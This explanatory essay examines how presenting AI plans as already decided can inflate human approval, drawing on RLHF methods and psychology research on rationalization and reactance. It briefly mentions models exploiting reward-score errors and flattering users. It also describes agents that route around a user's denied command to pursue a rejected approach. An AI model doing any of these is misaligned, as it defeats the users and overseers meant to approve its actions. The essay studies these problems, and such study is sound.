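# How presenting outcomes as already decided distorts human approval of AI plans

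## What an approval is supposed to show, and how a settled outcome can change it

Developers and users of AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems do. People compare a chatbot's answers, allow or refuse an AI agent's planned steps (an agent carries out tasks with software tools, for instance by running commands or editing files), and comment on AI projects that a company or public body proposes. Each of these responses is a *preference signal*, a rating, choice, approval or objection treated as evidence of what people want. A *reviewer* is a person asked to judge an AI system's plan, action or output.

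Reviewers often see a plan when it already looks settled, because the agent has begun work or the company has announced a date. A *fait accompli* is an outcome presented to people after it has been decided or carried out. Research on politics and consumer behaviour suggests that people can respond differently when an outcome looks final, although researchers disagree about in which direction and why. Very little of that research concerns AI plans.

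### Where human judgments enter AI

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The trained model reproduces whatever the text contains, including harmful and biased material, so they train it further on human judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, reviewers, called annotators, rank several of the model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people would approve of any given output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model until it tends to produce higher-scoring outputs.

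Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They leave the developer with a record of choices and no direct measure of quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way across this gap, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and ties the scores to the choices:

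P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When the developer tunes the language model towards high scores, a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, because too much tuning towards an imperfect score may lead the model to exploit the score's errors instead of improving. The scoring formula has no term for the reviewer's reasons, so picking A on its merits produces the same data as picking A because it seemed inevitable.

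Human comparisons now share this work with other sources of reward. Developers can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, and for open-ended tasks they can have a language model score answers against a written list of criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Human preferences still matter where no automatic check exists. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names them as one of the two dominant forms of supervision there, and the AI company Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a particular product depends on these preferences because, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process.

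Not every flaw in a trained model comes from its reviewers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, arises mainly in earlier stages of training, although many researchers have blamed human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does find pressure towards agreement in parts of the preference data, varying with the subject and whether the user's claim is true.

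Approval also controls what agents do while they work. Coding agents stop to ask whether they may run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service, and some present a whole plan before starting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, most of which probably concern routine commands. Approval of one part of the work may also reveal little about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

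In this setting an approval is primarily an authorization, but some proposed systems also use past approvals to predict what the user will permit next. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution against this because a long run of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they find refusals ambiguous as well. A user who clicks "deny" may object to one command or to the whole approach it belongs to. If the agent then looks for another route, it can avoid the denied command and still continue with an approach the user meant to reject.

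The remaining setting is public consultation. A council might ask residents about a planned data centre, or ask benefit claimants about software that would screen their claims. Some developers have used a version of this in training, which they call Collective Constitutional AI. Coyne explains that an outside body chosen to be representative selects written principles, and a language model then applies them to outputs.

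### What the judgment is for

Whether a settled outcome undermines a preference signal depends on what the signal was supposed to show, which developers seldom state. Coyne distinguishes three roles the signal can play. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early application of RLHF, screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Under *evidence*, annotators report something the designers could not know on their own, such as whether an output is false or whether the community would find it offensive. Under *authority*, a representative group of annotators has some standing to decide how a system should behave, much like a small legislature.

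If a designer wants reviewers to apply her own judgment, she loses little when they defer to a decision she has already made, because she wants them to agree with her. If she wants independent evidence, she loses a lot, because a reviewer who defers to her decision is repeating her opinion. If reviewers are supposed to have authority, they hardly exercise it by approving something they had no power to stop.

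Reviewers also may not have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotations range from answers with no opinion behind them, to preferences people form on the spot from whatever cues are available, to stable attitudes that persist across rewording and time. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their study did not vary whether an outcome looked settled, but a person without a firm view might base an answer on a cue such as a plan's status.

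### One plan, three conditions

In an invented example, an AI agent proposes to move a firm's customer records from an old database to a new system. The firm wants to know what its staff think, and it can describe the plan in three ways while keeping every other fact the same.

| Condition | What the reviewer reads about the plan's status |
|---|---|
| No-status | Nothing. The text describes the move and asks for a verdict. |
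| Open | "We have not decided yet, and the plan can still change." |
| Decided | "We have scheduled the move for the 14th." |

The firm assigns staff to the conditions at random, so the groups differ only by chance. In the no-status condition, 40 of 100 reviewers approve, compared with 58 of 100 in the decided condition. *Approval inflation* is the approval rate in the decided condition minus the rate in the no-status condition, for the same plan and the same facts. Here it is 18 percentage points. If the firm goes ahead only with majority support, adding the sentence about the 14th changes the result from rejection to approval.

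Inflation is a net figure. If the announcement won over 25 people and put off 7, inflation would still be 18, and if it put off more people than it won over, inflation would be negative. The no-status condition is also not fully neutral, because reviewers who aren't told a plan's status may guess at it, and some will guess that the firm has already decided. The open condition removes that guess. A gap between the open and no-status results would suggest that the baseline of 40 already includes some deference to a supposed decision.

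### Where the extra 18 could come from

Some reviewers may now like the plan through *rationalization*, which means coming to see an outcome more favourably because one is stuck with it. A staff member who had worried about losing records in the move might start to dwell on how slow the old database is. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies in which people's attitudes to a coming change, such as a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, improved once it took effect. In Laurin's study of Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, attitudes improved even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him. These findings apply to the database only by analogy, because they concern politics and compare an expected change with one in force, whereas the firm's staff are learning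 that a change is coming.

Other reviewers may dislike the move as much as before but approve it anyway because of *presumed futility*, the belief that objecting will not change the outcome. Objecting would also take time and perhaps lose them a manager's goodwill. These reviewers lack what survey researchers call *consequentiality*, a respondent's belief that the answer may affect an outcome they care about. Their silence need not be *learned helplessness*, which is passivity that follows experience of outcomes one could not control. For example, a new employee can read "scheduled for the 14th" and conclude that this particular objection is pointless. By contrast, a colleague whose earlier objections all failed may keep quiet even when the plan is still open.

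The announcement may also change reviewers' opinions by giving them information. A date in the calendar suggests that an engineer has tested the backups and a lawyer has read the new supplier's terms, so some reviewers may approve because they infer that someone competent has vetted the plan. Their opinion changes because of what they now believe about the move, not because they are stuck with it. If the engineer did test the backups, these reviewers have reasoned well, and it would be odd to call their approval distorted. But if nobody did, the firm may count 18 additional approvals that were based on a test that never happened.

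The total doesn't show how the 18 extra approvals divide among these groups, and all 18 could belong to any one of them. Suppose each group accounts for 6. The firm asks its 58 approvers, in confidence, what they would choose if the decision were theirs alone. The 6 who saw no point in objecting now say no, leaving 52. The firm then discloses that nobody has vetted the plan, and the 6 who had assumed otherwise withdraw their approval, leaving 46. The 6 who remain above the baseline of 40 are those who have come to like the move. A real firm would get a messier result. It would have to repeat both steps with the no-status group, because some of that group's 40 approvals may rest on similar guesses, and people do not always know why they approved.

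Each of these groups needs a different remedy. Reviewers who have come to accept the plan no longer have objections, so a promise to take objections seriously won't help. The firm has to ask them earlier, before the plan seems settled. Reviewers who see no point in objecting need evidence that an objection can work, such as the name of someone who can cancel the move and a deadline for reaching that person. Those who assume the plan has been vetted need to know who checked what, and which parts nobody checked. The wrong remedy can waste effort or do harm. For example, publishing a thorough engineering report will not prompt objections from staff who think the matter is closed, and may strengthen that belief.

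### Related problems

Approval inflation differs from four better-known problems that can also make an approval misleading. Fatigue builds up as a reviewer handles more requests, while a plan presented as settled could sway a fresh reviewer who sees only one request that day. Undue trust in automation means accepting a proposal because a machine made it, but in the example the same agent proposes the same move to both groups. Default effects arise when an option goes through unless someone acts, whereas every reviewer here has to answer. Flattery changes what the model writes, while approval inflation is a change in people's answers when the description of the plan stays the same.

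### Where the explanations part

Researchers disagree about whether presenting an outcome as settled raises or lowers approval. People may come to like what they expect, or they may show *reactance*, which means they value an option more and resist more when someone threatens their freedom to have it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) treats the two as divergent responses to policies that constrain freedom. In the database example, strong reactance would bring the decided group below 40. If some people responded one way and some the other, the average could stay at 40 even though many individuals had changed their answers.

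Another dispute is whether a settled outcome changes people's minds or only the answers they give. Social scientists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out weaknesses in both. Neither helps much in identifying a reviewer who sees no point in objecting, because that person says yes when asked and also clicks "approve".

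Even when someone sincerely changes their answer, it may be unclear whether the new answer should count. An *adaptive preference* is one shaped by what seems attainable instead of by the merits of the options. Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, and they discuss a view on which preferences may acceptably change through learning but not through a process the person doesn't notice. On that view, the reviewer who changes her mind after reading the engineer's report has given the firm a reason to proceed. It is much less clear what the firm may conclude from the approval of a colleague who came to like the move because it was going to happen.

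## The view that people come to favour what they expect to happen

Psychologists have long suspected that people, like the colleague in the database example, come to favour a change because they expect it to happen. Their evidence is about elections, tuition fees, smoking bans and art posters, not AI.

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) takes the idea from the psychologist William McGuire, who tested it in 1960 and later developed it with Claire McGuire. According to the McGuires' "rationalization postulate", people cope with the future by adjusting how desirable they find an event to match how likely they think it is. An unwelcome event starts to look better as it becomes more likely, which the McGuires called a "sweet lemon" rationalization. People also start to think less of a welcome event as it becomes less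 likely, like the sour grapes in Aesop's fable. If both effects occur, liking should rise steadily with perceived likelihood, whatever people thought of the event at first.

A student who expects a tuition rise and can't stop it may come to favour it in advance so as to mind it less. John Jost, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, had already proposed a further motive with Mahzarin Banaji. According to their system justification theory, people want to see the social arrangements they live under as legitimate, so they find merits in those arrangements even when they did not choose them and stand to lose by them. Kay and colleagues reasoned that people with this motive should begin to justify a likely outcome before it happens.

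The early evidence was mixed. Surveys had shown for decades that people tend to expect what they want. In the 1980 US presidential election, voters' expectations about who would win correlated at .51 with their preferences between Ronald Reagan and Jimmy Carter, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Wishful thinking would produce the same correlation, though, so a researcher has to change how likely an outcome seems and see whether people's liking for it changes too. McGuire did this in 1960 and found that liking did change with likelihood. The McGuires tried again in 1991 and found no effect. Kay and colleagues suspected that the events in the later study, such as higher ticket prices for major sports events, mattered too little to the students for them to adjust their preferences. They pointed to a 1982 lottery experiment by Tom Pyszczynski, in which people who thought they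 had a good chance of winning found the prize more attractive, but only when the prize was large.

### An invented forecast in the week before an election

To test the idea on something people did care about, Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people in the week before the 2000 presidential election between Al Gore and George W. Bush. The survey took place at San Francisco airport, a Palo Alto shopping mall and the Stanford campus. Each person first read one of five forecasts from a fictitious group of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The forecast was a Gore win by 51% to 43% or by 49% to 45%, a tie, or a Bush win by one of the same two margins. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's election would be for them, from 1 to 9.

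| Group | Rating of Bush as a Bush win looked likelier | Rating of Gore as a Gore win looked likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans (83) | Rose (p < .001) | Rose (p < .001) |
| Democrats (115) | Rose slightly (p = .07) | Rose (p < .05) |
| Nonpartisans (88) | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Republicans showed both kinds of rationalization, warming to Gore as his chances improved and cooling on Bush as his faded. Democrats clearly showed only the second kind, called sour grapes, by cooling on Gore as his chances faded. Their warming to Bush missed the usual threshold of a p-value below .05, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if the forecast had no effect. However, the paper also reports a test statistic for this trend (F = 16.83) that would normally go with a far smaller p-value, so one of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.

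Kay and colleagues had expected the nonpartisans' preferences not to shift because, on their account, people rationalize only outcomes they have a stake in. They also allow that these respondents may have had no strong favourite, or may have backed a third-party candidate who was never going to win. Either way, the result counts against a simple bandwagon effect, in which people drift towards whoever seems popular. A forecast of vote shares does show what other voters want, but if people were following the crowd, those with no firm allegiance should have been the easiest to sway. However, the evidence that partisans and nonpartisans differed is weaker than the table suggests, because the difference was statistically significant for Bush but narrowly missed significance for Gore.

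The shifts were also small compared with the existing disagreement between the parties. The published statistics imply that party accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings of Bush and the forecast for about 4%, when each is compared with the unexplained variation.

This limits how much rationalization alone could inflate approval. A Democrat who raises her rating of a Bush presidency from 2 to 3 has moved a good way by the standards of this experiment, but she still wouldn't vote for him. A yes-or-no verdict changes only when someone near the dividing line crosses it, and many of the people near that line are presumably those with little stake in the matter, whose ratings did not move in this experiment. In the database example, the staff most likely to change their verdict would be those who care a great deal about the move but are torn about it, such as an engineer who has maintained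 the old system for years and knows how slow it is. If a firm collected ratings, the average could rise while the number of approvals barely changed.

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had other weaknesses. It took place before a highly unusual American election, and some respondents dealt with a researcher face to face and may have wanted to make a good impression. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students answered anonymously in a mass testing session. Each student read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% likelihood of a tuition rise or cut, either very large or small, over the next three years. Students rated a large rise as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely. Their ratings of small changes did not vary with likelihood.

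Of the studies on this question, the tuition experiment comes closest to the comparison that defines approval inflation, because students saw the same proposal and only its apparent status varied. But every version gave a likelihood, so none matched the no-status condition, and none described the change as decided. Students also didn't take the percentages at face value. When Kay and colleagues asked a separate group of 183 students to rate how likely the changes seemed on a 9-point scale, the average answers were 4.26 for the 20% version, 4.63 for the 50% version and 6.00 for the 80% version. Even the students who read the highest figure were reacting to something like "probably". The tuition experiment also had twelve versions, so only about 17 students read each one.

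The students may also have learned something from the percentages. The survey attributed the trustees' estimate to national trends and Stanford's economic situation, so a student who read that a rise was 80% likely could infer that the university needed the money, and object less. A student who read that a cut was likely could infer that the university could afford it, and also object less. Students who reasoned this way would not be rationalizing, and would resemble the staff who assume that someone has vetted the database move.

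### Before and after a change takes effect

Kay and colleagues studied outcomes that were still uncertain. In the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Kristin Laurin examined whether people's attitudes toward a change they already knew was coming improved again once it arrived.

The smallest study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard, Laurin recruited residents through Facebook and surveyed 29 of them just before the ban took effect and 50 in the following week. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the later group saw the ban as less of an inconvenience and less of a threat to people's rights and freedoms. But the two groups were different people, and residents who respond to an advertisement about a ban already in force may differ from those who respond beforehand.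 The groups were also so small that the study had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a change of opinion within about a week. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

In the second study, Laurin surveyed Ontario smokers around the start of a 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant and bar patios. The smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and read the government's description of the coming law. In a follow-up survey, 127 answered two days before the law took effect and 121 answered two days after. Those who answered before the law gave about the same estimates as they had the first time. Those who answered afterwards reported having smoked less in the places where smoking was now banned. Laurin interprets this as smokers revising their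 memories so that the law would seem to affect them less.

This design is better than the San Francisco one because Laurin could compare each smoker's answer with their earlier one. It measures something different, though, since the smokers did not say they liked the law any better. Some may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher about smoking where it had just become illegal. If Laurin is right, the result should worry anyone who asks for feedback on a system after launch, because people may have changed both what they say the old arrangement was worth to them and what they think of the new one.

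The strongest of the three studies followed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. Laurin registered the design and analysis in advance, which prevented her from choosing the most flattering analysis later. She surveyed them in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after the inauguration. Nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump after the inauguration as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

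A ratio of nearly two to one may reflect a change in only a small share of people. It would fit a sample in which 40% warmed to Trump, 20% cooled and 40% didn't change, but also one in which 10% warmed, 5% cooled and the rest didn't change. The ratio also doesn't show how far anyone moved or whether any opponents became supporters.

Laurin attributes the effect to psychological realness, her term for the sense that a state of affairs is an immediate part of one's life. This sense is stronger when a situation seems stable and certain and people can't physically escape its consequences. She suggests that as it grows, people feel less able to change the situation and more able to change how they feel about it. In the inauguration study, respondents said that Trump's presidency felt more real after he took office, and this increase appeared to account for their warmer attitudes. But Laurin measured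 both changes in the same surveys, so it isn't clear which came first. Beginning to accept Trump might instead have made his presidency easier to picture.

Whether an outcome has taken effect matters for how far the result applies to plans. Staff who read that the database will move on the 14th are like Americans in mid-January, who knew who the next president would be but did not yet have him in office. Laurin found that attitudes improved further once he took office. If the same thing happens with AI systems, a survey taken the week after launch would show higher approval than one taken after the announcement, even if the system worked exactly as expected. Laurin concludes that polls on a coming measure overestimate the opposition it will face once it is in force.

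She does not claim that this always happens. People often say they intensely dislike the status quo, and she thinks how much they rationalize depends on both the issue and the person. For instance, support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while its ruling legalizing same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift. No direct replication of the three field studies seems to have appeared since 2018.

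### Choices that people cannot take back

In all the studies so far, someone else brought about the outcome. A reviewer who approves an agent's plan, however, is partly responsible for what follows. Separate research suggests that people grow fonder of their own choices when they can't undo them. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print black-and-white photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some were told that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and others that their choice was final.

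Students' liking for the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, rose if their choice was final and fell if they could still swap (p = .03). The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired. Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict their feelings, and these students did not expect the chance to swap to matter. However, the key comparison involved only 25 people, and the students knew before choosing whether they could swap later, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully.

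Gilbert and Ebert dealt with that objection in a further experiment. Students ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them whether they could exchange the poster only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice had moved their poster up by an average of 0.71 places, while the 15 who could exchange theirs had hardly changed its ranking (p = .05). However, the experimenter told students with a final choice that she wanted to check they were sure about it, and said nothing similar to the others. Being asked to confirm a choice might make a person more committed to it, whether or not it can be reversed.

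More evidence supports this finding than supports Laurin's. *Reversible decisions* (2013) takes it as established and reports three further studies of why it happens. In the Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, a researcher describes several studies, carried out with colleagues, in which people were less satisfied when they could reverse a decision. According to the researcher, the option draws attention to the aspects of the alternatives that make people less happy with what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert offer a similar explanation, using the example of a small sports car. A buyer who has to keep the car learns to enjoy how snug it is, while one who can still return it keeps noticing that it is tiny.

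Suppose two firms install the same AI system, and only one gives its staff a month in which they can vote to remove it. Those staff might rate the system lower because they are still examining it critically, and a manager who compared the two sets of ratings could conclude that the trial month was a mistake. But the staff would probably want the month. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would prefer to take part in the version that let them change their minds.

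### The losing side in 2020

If people come to favour whatever they are stuck with, supporters of a losing candidate should warm to the winner. Kay and colleagues cite research on six US presidential elections after which people whose candidate had lost rated the winner more highly and their own candidate less highly. They also cite a study of the 1994 election for governor of Texas, after which Democrats rated George W. Bush more favourably than before and adapted to his victory better than they had predicted. As Kay and colleagues point out, studies like these can't separate the effect of the result from everything else that happens around an election, such as news coverage and the winner's conduct.

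The 2020 presidential election allowed a cleaner comparison because the result came four days after voting ended. For *When election expectations fail*, Grant, Flores and colleagues (2021) anticipated the delay and randomly assigned people to a survey in either the first or second week after Election Day. Nobody knew who had won for most of the first week, and news organizations had declared Joe Biden the winner before the second began. The 1,236 respondents rated how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that their own vote and votes nationwide had been counted as intended.

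Democrats' average confidence rose from 3.92 to 4.37 between the two weeks, while Republicans' fell from 2.99 to 2.79. Independents hardly changed. The Republicans' fall was small and barely statistically significant (p = .047), although it was clearer when the question was about votes nationwide. Republicans in the second week also reported more negative emotions about the election than those in the first. They reported fewer positive emotions too, and this difference was larger. On these measures, Republicans showed no sign of becoming reconciled to losing.

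The comparison is weakened by a difference in response rates between the two periods. Of the 836 people assigned to each period, 583 answered in the first and 653 in the second. Grant and colleagues describe this difference as not significant, but a standard test on those counts gives a p-value well below .001. If angry Republicans were more willing to answer after Biden had won, some of the apparent change in opinion would be due to a change in who replied.

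Even taken at face value, the result does not refute rationalization. Grant and colleagues asked whether the count was legitimate, not how desirable a Biden presidency would be, so their Republicans could have lost faith in the count while minding Biden a little less. The Republicans had also expected Trump to win, whereas the McGuires' postulate concerns people who see an outcome coming. Grant and colleagues regard the loss of confidence as itself a rationalization. A voter who thinks highly of a candidate and watches him lose can reconcile the two by deciding that the votes were miscounted.

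That defence makes the theory harder to test. If losing voters may rationalize either by warming to the winner or by denying that he won, almost any reaction will fit unless the theory specifies in advance which to expect. One plausible answer is that people make peace with an outcome only once they accept that it is final. Hardly anyone doubted in January 2017 that Trump would take office, whereas in November 2020 his supporters could still hope that a court would reverse the result. Experiments by Laurin and colleagues support this answer, since participants viewed a restriction more favourably when it was sure to take effect and less favourably when it was not. The tuition experiment fits less well, because students there adjusted to a rise that they considered merely probable. If finality matters, an announcement that the database will move on the 14th should win over only the staff who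 believe it. Staff at a firm that has postponed the last three such dates would have little reason to start liking the new system.

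## The view that people resist what is imposed on them

Staff who doubt that the database will really move on the 14th may turn against the move. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance, the urge to defend a threatened freedom. If he is right, announcing an outcome should make people approve of it less, the opposite of what the McGuires expected.

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, a person has a freedom, meaning a behaviour they know about and feel able to carry out. Second, something limits or removes it. Third, the person becomes motivated to get it back. Fourth, they act on that motivation. They may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever imposed the restriction. The forbidden thing also tends to become more attractive. In an early experiment by Brehm, which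 Laurin and colleagues describe, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

A reviewer's answer would show only part of this resistance. For example, a staff member could approve the database move but keep a private copy of the old records, and the firm would record only the approval.

The theory also implies that an announcement will not provoke reactance in everyone. People feel reactance only when they think a freedom of theirs is under threat, and staff who never had any say over databases may not feel that they have lost one. The firm could accidentally create that feeling if it asks for their verdict and mentions in the same message that it has scheduled the move, because it then offers them a say and appears to withdraw it. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people also find a source more threatening when it has power over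 them or speaks with authority, so the same message might provoke more resistance if it comes from a chief executive than if it comes from a colleague.

Brehm expected reactance when people had already lost a freedom, as well as when one was under threat, and some field evidence supports him. In Hidden Brain's *You're Not the Boss of Me!*, Rosenberg says that after Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, residents came to rate them more highly than people in other Florida cities did. By contrast, the San Franciscans in Laurin's later study grew more relaxed about losing their plastic water bottles. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a study finding that college students who were now underage drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21.

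### Certain and almost certain

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to explain why researchers kept finding both rationalization and reactance. They noticed that most studies of rationalization concerned events that had already happened or definitely would, while studies of reactance mostly concerned restrictions that people could get around (someone who can't have a record as a gift, for instance, can still buy it). They therefore proposed that how people respond to a restriction depends on its "absoluteness", meaning how complete, certain and permanent it is. A law is less absolute if it exempts some people, still needs approval, is hard to enforce or may soon be repealed.

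For the first of two experiments, researchers recruited 76 students, who all read that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a single score.

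Compared with students who had read nothing about a law, those who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (p = .04), while those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably. The second difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. Among students who drove much less than average, neither version of the law made a detectable difference, as the election forecasts had not reliably changed nonpartisans' views.

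Unlike the tuition experiment, this one had both a decided condition and a no-status condition, so the gap between them is approval inflation, measured with ratings instead of votes. The gap was positive when the law was certain. But each group had only about 25 students, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 of a standard deviation or larger, and its estimates could easily be too large.

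The students may also have taken the law's certainty as a sign that it was sensible, since a law that is certain to pass has presumably met less opposition than one that officials could still vote down. To test this explanation, Laurin and colleagues recruited 258 US residents for a second experiment, about a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants read that the ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely, or read only about the dangers of phone use. Half read about the United States and half about India.

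An American who reads that India will definitely ban using a phone while driving learns that a government found the idea sensible, but loses no freedom. Reading about India had no clear effect on participants, though it should have if they were only inferring that the law was a good one. Compared with those who read about India, participants who read about the United States cared less about using a phone while driving when the ban was certain, but more when it was very likely or somewhat likely.

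This is good evidence that people respond to having something at stake, but it doesn't entirely rule out inference, because Americans may reasonably think their own government's decision is better evidence of what suits American roads than India's is.

The second experiment also supports approval inflation less strongly than the paper suggests. The relevant comparison is between Americans who read about a ban in their own country and those who read about no ban at all. Each such comparison involves two groups, so its statistical test should have one degree of freedom (the number of groups minus one). The paper reports three, which appears to be a mistake, because the separate results roughly add up to the overall result only if each has one. Correcting this raises the p-values.

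| Ban in the United States | Value placed on phone use, compared with no mention of a ban | Published p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Lower | .02 | .06 |
| Very likely | Higher | .04 | .10 |
| Somewhat likely | Higher | .001 | .02 |

After the correction, only the last of these differences has a p-value below .05, whereas all three comparisons between the United States and India do. Together, the experiments make it fairly credible that certain and uncertain restrictions have different effects, but they leave more doubt about how either compares with saying nothing.

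Laurin offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. She argues that people are better off giving up the fight against a restriction they can't change. If they have a chance of beating it, wanting the restricted thing more helps by motivating them to fight. In the paper, she and her colleagues allow that some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, even if the restrictions were certain. Their example is a government announcement that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

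Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, discuss a related account that draws on Brehm's later work on motivation. It holds that people's motivation to resist depends on how much the freedom matters to them and how hard it would be to restore. They make little effort when restoring the freedom is impossible, or when it is so easy that little effort is needed. This would explain why resistance disappears when a restriction becomes certain, but not why people should then like the restriction more than if nobody had mentioned it. Explaining that still requires some other process, such as rationalization.

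### Why an "open" label is not neutral

If Laurin and colleagues are right, describing a plan as "certain" can raise approval, while describing it as "almost certain" can lower it. This complicates the comparison between versions of the database plan. Suppose 30 of 100 staff approve when the firm says the plan can still change, compared with 40 when it gives no status. The gap could come from deference in the no-status group, but staff in the open group may instead have liked the move less because they saw a chance to stop it. In that case, 30 would be no better a measure of their opinion of the move than the 58 approvals in the decided group.

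However, neither experiment included a plan that was completely undecided. The government intended to introduce even the "somewhat likely" ban, although there was a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down. "Scheduled for the 14th, subject to the board's approval" is closer to what the participants read than "We have not decided yet", which is a milder threat and may provoke less resistance.

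Telling people they can refuse a request may make them more likely to agree to it. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request increased compliance and reduced reactance. They caution that similar reminders can fail or backfire, for example when the message is already gently worded. People in the free-to-refuse research could turn down the request themselves, whereas participants in the driving experiments could only hope that officials would vote against the law. The effect of labeling a plan as open might therefore depend on who has the power to stop it.

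The driving experiments and the tuition experiment also conflict somewhat, although Kay worked on both. The Stanford students adjusted to a merely probable tuition rise, whereas the Americans who read that a phone ban was very likely seem to have resisted it. Perhaps the students didn't feel they were losing a freedom, because a tuition rise costs money but doesn't forbid anything. Testing a single policy at every level from unlikely to certain would help to settle this, but neither team did.

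### Larger studies and vaccine mandates

No direct replication of the 2012 experiments seems to have appeared. The largest related project, *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025), compares planned policies with policies already in force. It combines survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments involving another 4,629. According to a university press release (Becker, 2025), the researchers asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as a vaccine mandate, a speed limit, and taxes on alcohol and meat. Half the participants considered a measure about to take effect, and half read that it had been in place for a year.

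Reactance was much stronger before a measure took effect than afterwards. Granulo and colleagues attribute this mainly to people thinking more about their personal losses beforehand and more about society's gains afterwards. In one experiment, emphasizing the social benefits in advance reduced the initial resistance.

These samples are much larger than those of Laurin and colleagues, and the result fits the view that people come to accept restrictions once they are in place. But it provides little evidence about whether an announcement lowers approval. All the participants in this comparison read either that the measure was coming or that it was already in force, so no group judged the measure without being told its status. Participants who read that a speed limit had been in force for a year could also infer that it had not caused a disaster, which is a reason to object less.

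Research on vaccine mandates helps show who resists. *Reactance revisited* (Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm, 2021), a study of 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans, found that compulsory COVID-19 vaccination provoked more reactance in people who had little intention of getting vaccinated. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a later study in which a message calling vaccination mandatory increased reactance only among people generally prone to it. In the database example, the firm might therefore find strong resistance among the few people who depend on the old system, even if the average approval rate hardly changed.

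Resistance to one imposed decision can also extend to others. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) used surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, and found that reactance to a COVID-19 mandate could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective measures. Likewise, if an employer forces through one unpopular AI system, staff may be more likely to resist the next one.

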